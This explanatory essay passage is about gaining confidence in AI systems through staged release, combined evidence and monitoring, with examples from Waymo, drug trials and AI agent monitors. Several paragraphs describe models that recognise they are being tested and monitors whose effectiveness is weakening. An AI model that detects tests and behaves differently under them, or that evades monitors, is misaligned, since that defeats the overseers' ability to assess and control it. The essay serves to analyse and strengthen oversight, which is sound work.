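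One way to build confidence in a new AI system is to combine several kinds of evidence with a gradual release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends staged deployment, live monitoring, procedures for handling incidents and repeated reauthorisation.

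Gradual release directly addresses the concern that tests may not resemble real use, because its evidence comes from real use. Suppose a developer first allows 100,000 uses. If the true rate of serious failures is 0.1%, about 100 will occur, and the developer can stop before ten million uses produce 10,000. If none occur, the rule of three lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.003%, or 300 failures in ten million uses. Gradual release depends on someone noticing the failures and being able to repair the damage. It also depends on later users resembling the early ones, who may be unusually careful and make ordinary requests.

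Waymo's gradual expansion worked about as well as one could hope, but it also shows the limits of this approach. The company had driven on city streets for years before it took passengers onto freeways. When the cars failed there, both Waymo and the regulator could withdraw them from freeways alone. California let them keep driving on ordinary streets, where the evidence for their safety is much better. Monitoring caught the problem twice, but a period of use after the first correction didn't establish that the correction had worked.

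Combining different kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each independently miss 10% of dangerous flaws, only 0.1% of flaws get past all three. But if half of each check's misses share one cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, about 5% get past all three. Anthropic uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability. These are less alike than four benchmarks would be, though a model that recognises tests could affect more than one of them.

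The comparison with medicine is weakest on test results. Testers can't reliably keep a model from detecting that it is being tested, whereas a drug can't detect a trial, and researchers can keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting. Developers also replace their models before long records can build up, while a drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so its record keeps growing.

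Many uses require little trust in the model. Scorzato notes that when people can verify each answer by other means, as with a candidate drug that a laboratory will test anyway, the check provides the reliability and the model only speeds up the search. Similarly, the grower could have a picker inspect every crate the sorter approves. Such checks aren't practical when a system has to act immediately, like a self-driving car, or when the concern is what it misses, such as ripe tomatoes it has thrown away.

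Developers often use a second AI system to monitor AI agents that work through long tasks. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and tries to stop harmful steps before they take effect, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. This protects users from some failures that testing missed, but it depends on properties of the agent that can change with each new model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked those properties in AISI's tests of new models and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. A developer who cites monitors to justify a release therefore has to test them again with every new model.
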